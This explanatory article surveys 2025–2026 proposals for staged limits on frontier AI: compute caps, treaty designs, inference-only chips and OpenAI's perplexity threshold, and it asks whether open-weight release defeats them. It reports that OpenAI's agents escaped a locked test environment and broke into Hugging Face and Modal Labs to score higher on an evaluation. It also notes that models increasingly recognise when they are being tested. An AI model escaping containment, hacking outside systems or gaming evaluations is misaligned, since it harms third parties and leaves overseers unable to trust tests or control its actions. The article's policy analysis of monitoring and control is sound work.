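# Staged restrictions on AI development, and whether open release defeats them

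## What staged restrictions are, and the argument from open release

A staged restriction on AI development lets developers advance to a set limit, but no further until they meet a stated condition. The limit may apply to the computing power used to build a system, the ability the system shows in tests, or the ways its developers use it. Once developers meet the condition, they may continue, usually to another limit with its own condition. Companies and researchers proposed several such rules in 2026. Most would apply only to the few companies that build frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The main objection is that other developers build similar systems and some release them for anyone to download, so restricting the leading companies may delay a capability without preventing it.

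### How a model is trained and released

A model of this kind consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights each time to reduce the error. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward it for good results, to shape its behaviour and bring out particular skills.

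Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this sequence in a post that OpenAI published in November 2026. He stressed that it is hard to predict which abilities a model will pick up in pretraining. His colleagues had tracked one measure of prediction error for years, but it was not clear beforehand whether any particular value would bring strong skills in cybersecurity or mathematics. A regulator therefore has to limit something measurable that tends to go along with a dangerous skill, or rely on tests of a model that already exists, because it cannot simply tell engineers to leave the skill out.

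Training a frontier model takes enormous resources. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in an interview with Nautilus that OpenAI needed four to six months and more than 100,000 specialised chips to train GPT-6 Astra. Training produces a set of computer files that cost almost nothing to copy, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used in training.

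With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and everyone else sends requests to them, as users of ChatGPT do. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. They can then run the model without the developer being able to monitor it, and train it further, including to remove the refusals the developer built in.

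A model needs more than published weights to be open-source. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and either the training data or enough detail to reconstruct it, because the weights alone do not show how the model was made. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data, and some add licence terms that forbid certain uses. These limits matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but they matter little for a restriction on capability, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model, and licence terms bind only people who respect them or whom a court can reach.

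### Four kinds of restriction

A compute cap bars developers from training a model with more than a set amount of compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), or from holding or using more than a set amount of computing hardware. Compute appeals to regulators because they can in principle count it before the model exists. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a research group called the AI Futures Project, describes a similar restriction. American companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust those shares as it measured how fast capabilities were rising. This would limit how much of its hardware each company could use to make models more capable, but not the size of any single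 training run.

A limit on measured ability sets a capability threshold, a level of performance at which a stop or a new duty applies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, proposes successive thresholds based mainly on how well a model predicts text. Such a limit still applies when developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, which a fixed compute cap would miss, but it requires everyone to agree on the test.

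Waiting periods and safety conditions restrict the use of a finished AI model, particularly for building its successor, until a set time has passed or there is evidence of safety. These rules are motivated by worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, in the full form without human involvement. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should let a model assist their AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group would eventually like outside assessors to estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the government to keep that risk below a maximum.

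A capability ban prohibits building systems that can do a specified thing, whatever their intended use. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, issued a Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 that has gathered more than 134,000 signatures. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. They would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

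Any of these four can be staged or not, depending on what ends it. A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. A plain pause ends on a date, whether or not anyone has learned to build safer systems by then. Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers proposed one in a working paper released in October 2026. For about ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. Pachocki's proposal is fully staged, with a first limit, a concrete milestone in people's ability to monitor models, and then further limits.

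In practice, how a restriction is classified depends on its condition. If nobody knows how to judge whether "broad scientific consensus" exists, the Statement on Superintelligence comes close to a permanent ban. If developers certify their own compliance with a condition, it may restrict them very little. Waiting periods are hard to classify because time alone satisfies them, but they apply again to every new model and so break development into steps.

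### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of late 2026

The idea of holding back frontier AI development reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter contains the beginnings of a staged rule, since the signatories also held that powerful systems should be developed only once developers are confident they can manage the risks. But the proposed pause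 has a minimum length and no test for when it should end. The letter mentions leaked models, which the signatories hoped to trace with watermarks, but not developers who publish their weights on purpose.

The laboratories did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying control on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

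By the summer of 2026 he and many others in the industry saw things differently. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

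On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* gives an early count of signatures, which later passed 1,300. The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, pointed out that it asks for preparations to make slowing down possible, not for a slowdown now. That modesty helps to explain why the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than the letter admits, criticized the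 wording as "softpedaling". Support was also thinner among ordinary staff than among the famous names. By one rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by the first evening, with Anthropic close to 10%.

Open release was already in dispute that month. The Next Web noted that the laboratories had championed openness only days before their employees asked for a way to slow down. Anthropic was a partial exception. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the company did not sign a July letter in favour of open models. In its own statement three days later, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

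In September Amodei called for slower progress, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, and said that pacing does not mean halting. The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. On 30 November OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, published proposals within hours of each other. OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to agree on limits with each other, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation, including a compulsory wait before a much more capable model may help to build its successor. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies this as the central difference between them and notes that neither company proposes to stop development.

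Governments have done less. Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

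### The argument from open release

Proposals for staged restrictions have raised doubts about open-weight developers from the start. In July Axios reported a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where open-weight models were closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. When Pachocki proposed his limit in November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raised the question of whether rival laboratories and open-weight developers would accept it.

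1. The limit binds only some developers.
2. Other developers reach the same level of capability soon afterwards.
3. Some of those developers publish their weights.
4. Nobody can recall published weights or keep their use within conditions.
5. So the limit delays the capability without preventing it.

The first premise depends on who the rule covers. A national law applies only to companies within its jurisdiction, and an agreement among laboratories applies only to those that join. Amodei's proposed law would deliberately exclude smaller companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A wider rule could make the premise false. Fithian and his co-authors study a case in which both the United States and China want to pause if each can verify that the other complies.

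The argument depends heavily on what "soon" means in the second premise. The relevant quantity is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. A lag of a few months calls for different policies from a lag of several years. Followers may also owe part of their speed to the leaders. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, the lag measured while the leaders are still advancing understates how long the followers would need if the leaders stopped. Limited hardware could also slow Chinese companies, since Fithian claims that all of China has less of it than OpenAI. But algorithmic efficiency improves every year, which reduces the compute needed for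 any given capability, so a developer without enough compute to reach a level today may be able to reach it later.

One publisher is enough to satisfy the third premise. Developers choose whether to publish, and may stop for commercial reasons or because their government insists. But a thief who posted a closed model's weights online would produce the same result without any decision by the developer, which is why proposals to limit capability so often come with demands for better security.

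The fourth premise is the most secure as a matter of engineering. Once strangers hold copies of a file, its author cannot disable them. But they need chips to run it, which leaves one possible way to restrict its use. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and another co-author of the October paper, told Nautilus that manufacturers could build chips that run only approved models. The weights would still circulate, but fewer and fewer machines could use them. Nobody has such a system yet, and existing chips would need separate controls in the meantime.

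Even if all four premises hold, the argument proves less than many people who use it suppose. It nearly defeats the case for a limit meant to stop a capability from ever existing, but someone who wants time to prepare can accept every step and still favour a limit. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if well spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. To show that a limit does harm, a critic must also show that the developers who overtake the restricted ones would be less careful or more hostile. The fear that limits would let China take the lead is a claim of this kind, and it needs its own evidence.

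### The commercial objection

The objection also has a commercial version, which would apply even if every model were closed. Companies that sell AI have reason to weaken a limit, interpret it loosely or abandon it once they start losing customers because of it.

The sums involved make the incentive easy to believe. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic has acknowledged the same pressure to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the company's stock-market prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The post also questions Anthropic's announcement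 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, because no outsider saw the original date. The point about verification is sound, but the suggestion that the delay was mostly for show is weaker. The post partly withdraws that suggestion, since the prospectus also mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

But competition also gives a company good reason to want a rule that slows its rivals, if it would lose ground by slowing down alone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for such a rule. A binding law with outside inspection would answer much of the commercial objection, but it would not stop a developer beyond its reach from publishing weights.

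## Limits on computing power

A restriction on AI development has to apply to something developers need and inspectors can find. Most proposals would limit computing hardware. Anyone can copy a training program, and researchers can change employers or countries. But nobody can train a frontier model without many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make.

### Why hardware is the usual target

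*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies compute as a practical target because authorities can detect large amounts of it, deny it to particular buyers, and measure it. These properties owe much to the small number of suppliers, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, and ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

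China is the main exception. It has a growing chip industry, and Fithian told Nautilus that it can build the second-best type of printing machine, though it still needs components from abroad.

Regulators can also estimate compute before training starts. If they wait for test results, the model's files already exist and someone may have copied them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, and accept compute limits only as a substitute.

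### How to count training compute

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. For models that predict text, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations a computer does for each weight and each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each weight to reduce the error takes about four more.

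For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get an estimate 18 times too high.

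If a developer keeps those figures secret, an inspector can estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Suppose the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ran at 40% of their top speed for five months. The total would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are faster, so the real figure could be several times higher.

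A legal limit also has to specify which operations count. Computers can do the same training at higher or lower numerical precision, and lower-precision arithmetic is faster. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted counts the raw number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower its official total by changing the number format.

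### Two early designs for a global cap

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two AI policy researchers, drafted a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023. It would ban AI systems above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between that level and a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Member states would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year and could lift it once a new international agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty is therefore a staged restriction, although the draft does not define "compelling evidence".

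The treaty would bind only the states that ratify it, and two ratifications would bring it into force. At first those states would largely monitor their own compliance, by reporting the number and location of the advanced chips they hold in large concentrations. The draft leaves inspections by independent evaluators to later negotiations. The most likely evidence of a breach would therefore be an undeclared data centre or a report from an employee. Member states would report suspected breaches to the UN Security Council.

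Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty has a strict rule on model weights but weak means of enforcing it. States would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of systems above the moratorium threshold. This would ban both publishing such a model and keeping a copy from before the treaty. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed by mid-2025, and expect that developers will have openly released many of them. Miotti and Wasil propose no way to find copies of these models.

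Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher limit and adds one on speed. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests capping the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a system when he wrote. He would also limit running systems to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which by his conversion is about the output of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first with good-faith estimates each quarter and eventually with cryptographic proof.

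Aguirre's limits would bind developers and operators in every country that joins, and China and the United States would have to be among them. Much of the checking would happen inside the chips. Each chip would use a secret key to sign messages, so that a controller, by default the company that sold the chip, could identify it. The controller could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds, since no signal travels faster than light. It could also limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. Alternatively, it could license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until the controller renewed the licence. A missing signature or an unexpected location would be evidence of a breach.

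Aguirre argues that current chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's security features, and they cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they would send inspectors. The disagreement matters a great deal in practice because Aguirre's scheme would need the cooperation of only a handful of hardware companies, while physical inspection requires governments to admit foreign officials to their data centres.

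Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules, whereas the US export rules of January 2025 exempted published weights. He would have assessors assume that users will strip out any safeguard they can remove, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very strong. His licensing system could also affect weights that are already public, because a chip without a valid licence would not run them, though people who already own chips without the necessary controls could still use them.

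### The MIRI agreement

The text by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed of the treaty designs. They published it in November 2025 to show what it would take to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, perhaps for decades. It contains three limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement prohibits any training run.
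- Above 10²³ FLOP, it prohibits further training of an existing model, including any model from before the agreement.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Member states would therefore have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and each state would update its register at least every 90 days.

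Inspectors would be suspicious of high-speed cabling between chips in a facility that claims only to serve customers, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. They could repeat a declared job to see whether it matches the owner's description. Training code that uses a method outside an approved list would suggest forbidden research. To find hidden sites, governments would rely on sales records, power consumption, intelligence services and informants, to whom members would offer asylum. They could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours if the United States and China both agreed.

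Larger clusters are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think that authorities can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their legal limit of 16 chips is therefore well below the size at which they expect detection to be reliable.

The agreement would also restrict research, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models by finding better methods. It would ban work on more efficient general training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips, as well as publishing or teaching such research. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.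 But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

The members would form a coalition led by the United States and China. They would not sell AI chips to outsiders, and the agreement would permit sabotage or military strikes against a dangerous project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for this, so they also describe a gradual route. The two countries would begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then exchange confidential information about data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspections before the limits took effect. Governments might lift the limits after establishing strong protection against misuse and seeing years of demonstrated success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the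 goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their 10²³ limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving those weights much. Even so, by the formula above, someone could train DeepSeek-V3 on another 45 billion tokens before having to report it, far more than is needed to remove a model's refusals. The agreement also does not ban publishing weights from a permitted training run. It relies on the limits to prevent anyone from producing weights too dangerous to publish.

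The next table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that owners could keep outside a declared facility, would need to reach each threshold. It extends a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

| Training compute | What happens at this level | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil: safeguards required | 18 hours |
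| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: report and approval required | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil, and Scher and colleagues: general ban | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Keep the Future Human: report required | 20 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Keep the Future Human: general ban | 2,000 years |

Small clusters are a poor way to break the general bans. But anyone with 16 H100s and a downloaded model could exceed the limit on further training in under three months, with no inspector present.

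### Rules on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026 avoid the problem of hidden clusters by covering only the leading American companies, whose data centres are well known. They start with a temporary pause, during which these companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. After the pause, the companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research.

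Auditors with about the same access as employees would check the accounts and make sure that work for customers does not secretly feed back into training. A company could, for instance, have a friendly firm generate training data with its model and then buy that data. The proposal therefore forbids companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. Evidence of a breach might be a fake customer, a training set that contains forbidden data, or an employee's testimony. The group expects that whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough on their own.

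Safety research is harder to audit because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its products would then be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that abuse would do little harm, and raise it once the system works. Even then, the group assumes in its model that safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute directly for capabilities research.

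However, a percentage limit allows more computing power as a company grows. If a company doubles its stock of chips, it can use twice as much compute to make models more capable while staying within its 5% share, unless the regulator changes the shares. The effect of a given cut is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. That is reassuring for anyone worried about the American lead, but it also means the rule would slow the companies less than the percentages suggest.

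The proposal does not address publishing model weights. An American company could meet every quota and still release its best model. It might hesitate to do so because it would also have to find customers for 70% of its compute. Developers abroad would face no limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely, so it regards the domestic rule as a way to gain some time and prepare for an international agreement.

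### Chips that cannot train new models

The ten-year pause that Fithian, Holliday and others propose depends on a technical difference between training a model and running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Inference requires only some of the operations that training needs, so manufacturers can design a chip that does inference well but is impractical for training. One version would build an approved model's design and weights permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist. They are a poor investment while developers replace their models so often, but a pause on new models would remove that drawback.

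*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible, with one to four years of development. It also warns that engineers could probably use some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Designers would therefore have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, with a limitation that could withstand a serious effort to get around it.

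The plan assumes that the United States and China both take part. The direct burden would fall on chipmakers and their suppliers, and the few governments that host these companies could control their output. Existing chips are a bigger problem because they can still train models. Fithian proposes that authorities find and register most of them, partly through tax records, since a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment has good reason to declare it. Owners would retire these chips once enough of the new ones were available.

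To go well beyond today's frontier, a cheat would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a single computer training a small model might escape detection. They say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

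The public descriptions of the plan do not include a ban on publishing weights, but fewer people would be able to retrain a large published model as the old chips disappear. Holliday's chips that accept only approved models would also make unapproved models harder to run. Until the old chips are gone, anyone who owns some could run and modify published weights as before, and small open-weight models run on ordinary laptops anyway.

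### How well compute predicts danger

All these designs assume that more compute makes a model more dangerous. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed this in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

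One of her comparisons is between two open-weight models, Falcon 180B from 2023 and the smallest version of Llama 3 from 2024. The Llama model outperforms Falcon, though it has only 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Llama's developers used about 15 trillion, so the formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have stopped Falcon but permitted the stronger Llama model.

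The example is a serious problem for any threshold that stays fixed for years. But Llama's developers had an extra year of progress to draw on, so it is weaker evidence against the claim that, among models from the same period, those trained with much more compute tend to be more capable. Hooker herself suggested thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk. Specialised models are a harder problem for compute thresholds. Aguirre accepts that an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses might deserve strict treatment even if narrow.

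A rule that counts only pretraining would not cover the improvements developers make afterward, so Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run. They exclude methods that do not change the weights, such as better prompts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their laws on pretraining while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computation on each answer.

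This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one decides how long it works on a problem and how many copies run at once. The model can therefore become more useful after release without further training. Aguirre's speed limit is the only proposed cap that directly limits computation during use, and at about 100,000 H100s it would affect only the largest operators. Scher and colleagues admit that authorities can check for new training much more easily than for dangerous uses of an existing model. In August 2025 they considered this tolerable because the models of the time did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and many of the 2026 proposals respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement.

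Compute thresholds are usually defended as only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use them to decide which models need a closer look, but should not rely on them alone to decide what developers must do. This is a good defence where the threshold triggers a report or a test, because the developer of a harmless model just loses some time on paperwork. It is weaker for a ban, because no closer look follows and developers cannot build even the models that would have been harmless.

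Regulators can also lower a threshold as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil provide for yearly reviews. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. Tests of permitted models would show when a lower limit was necessary. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, within four years 16 H100s could do in nine days what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Regulators would then have to search for clusters so small that they could hardly find them, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

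Lowering the limit also has no effect on weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues tried to allow for this by setting their proposed limit below the level of the leading models of 2025 and by arguing that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system. But DeepSeek-V3, trained before they proposed the limit, used about three times the computing power it would allow, and its weights are still available to download.

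## Limits on how well a model predicts text

A compute cap gets weaker every time researchers learn to train an equally good model with less computing power. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would instead limit how well a pretrained model can predict text. Developers would agree on the limit, and nobody would train a better predictor until people had become better at monitoring AI systems.

### What OpenAI proposes

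Jakub Pachocki proposed limiting how well models predict text on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay on OpenAI's website. Perplexity is a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, so the limit would be a score that no model may go below. Developers would commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and specify in advance what they must achieve before crossing it. They would then set the next limit.

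Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Many current models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of deception or forbidden plans. He expects today's ways of auditing models to become less reliable as models improve and more often recognise that someone is testing them. He would also like developers to agree on how to evaluate stronger models, and to look for holes in each model's safety case (the argument that it is safe to use) by the time anyone first uses the model.

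OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when one model suddenly began to produce major results. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and that research on monitoring would probably not keep up. A limit on a model's text-prediction score would apply whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries.

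In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity as a basis for shared thresholds. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that the condition for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor models. They also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. Those limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve.

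Perplexity can rank models against each other, but it is poorly suited to limiting how capable they become relative to people. Nobody judges programmers, for example, by how well they predict the next few characters of a file. Someone would still have to decide which perplexity score makes a model too capable.

### How to calculate the score

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The test looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. For a text of N tokens, the score is the negative average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

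log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 0. Engineers also call the log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30. Dividing by three and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The token with the lowest probability contributes more to the total than the other two together.

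The score rewards confidence in the right token as well as correct guesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. For example, a model might give the right token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.45 in another, where it gives a wrong token 0.55. Its best guess is right once, and its score is 0.45. Another model gives the right token 0.55 in both places, so its best guess is right twice, but its score is worse, at 0.60.

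### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which most companies would treat as a trade secret. The table gives the values he discusses. The third column, calculated from his figures, shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct next token. The calculation assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
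|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects new capabilities but does not know which |

These scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of its training data. Public text is a poor choice because a model may have seen it in training and partly memorised it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4.5* reports that OpenAI had already moved away from public benchmarks for that reason. But the code is secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. Code also covers only a narrow part of what a model has learned, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models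 such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

Microsoft is a partial exception. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819, similar to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore use the same test, but Microsoft did not check the scores OpenAI reported for its own models. Mowshowitz also relays a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

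It is also uncertain how much of a model's ability the score explains. Pachocki attributes new abilities largely to better prediction, and lower scores did accompany them. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but points out that nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the fall to 0.76 may not be what made the mathematical results possible. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is Pachocki's extrapolation and does not correspond to any known danger.

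### Forecasting a score before training

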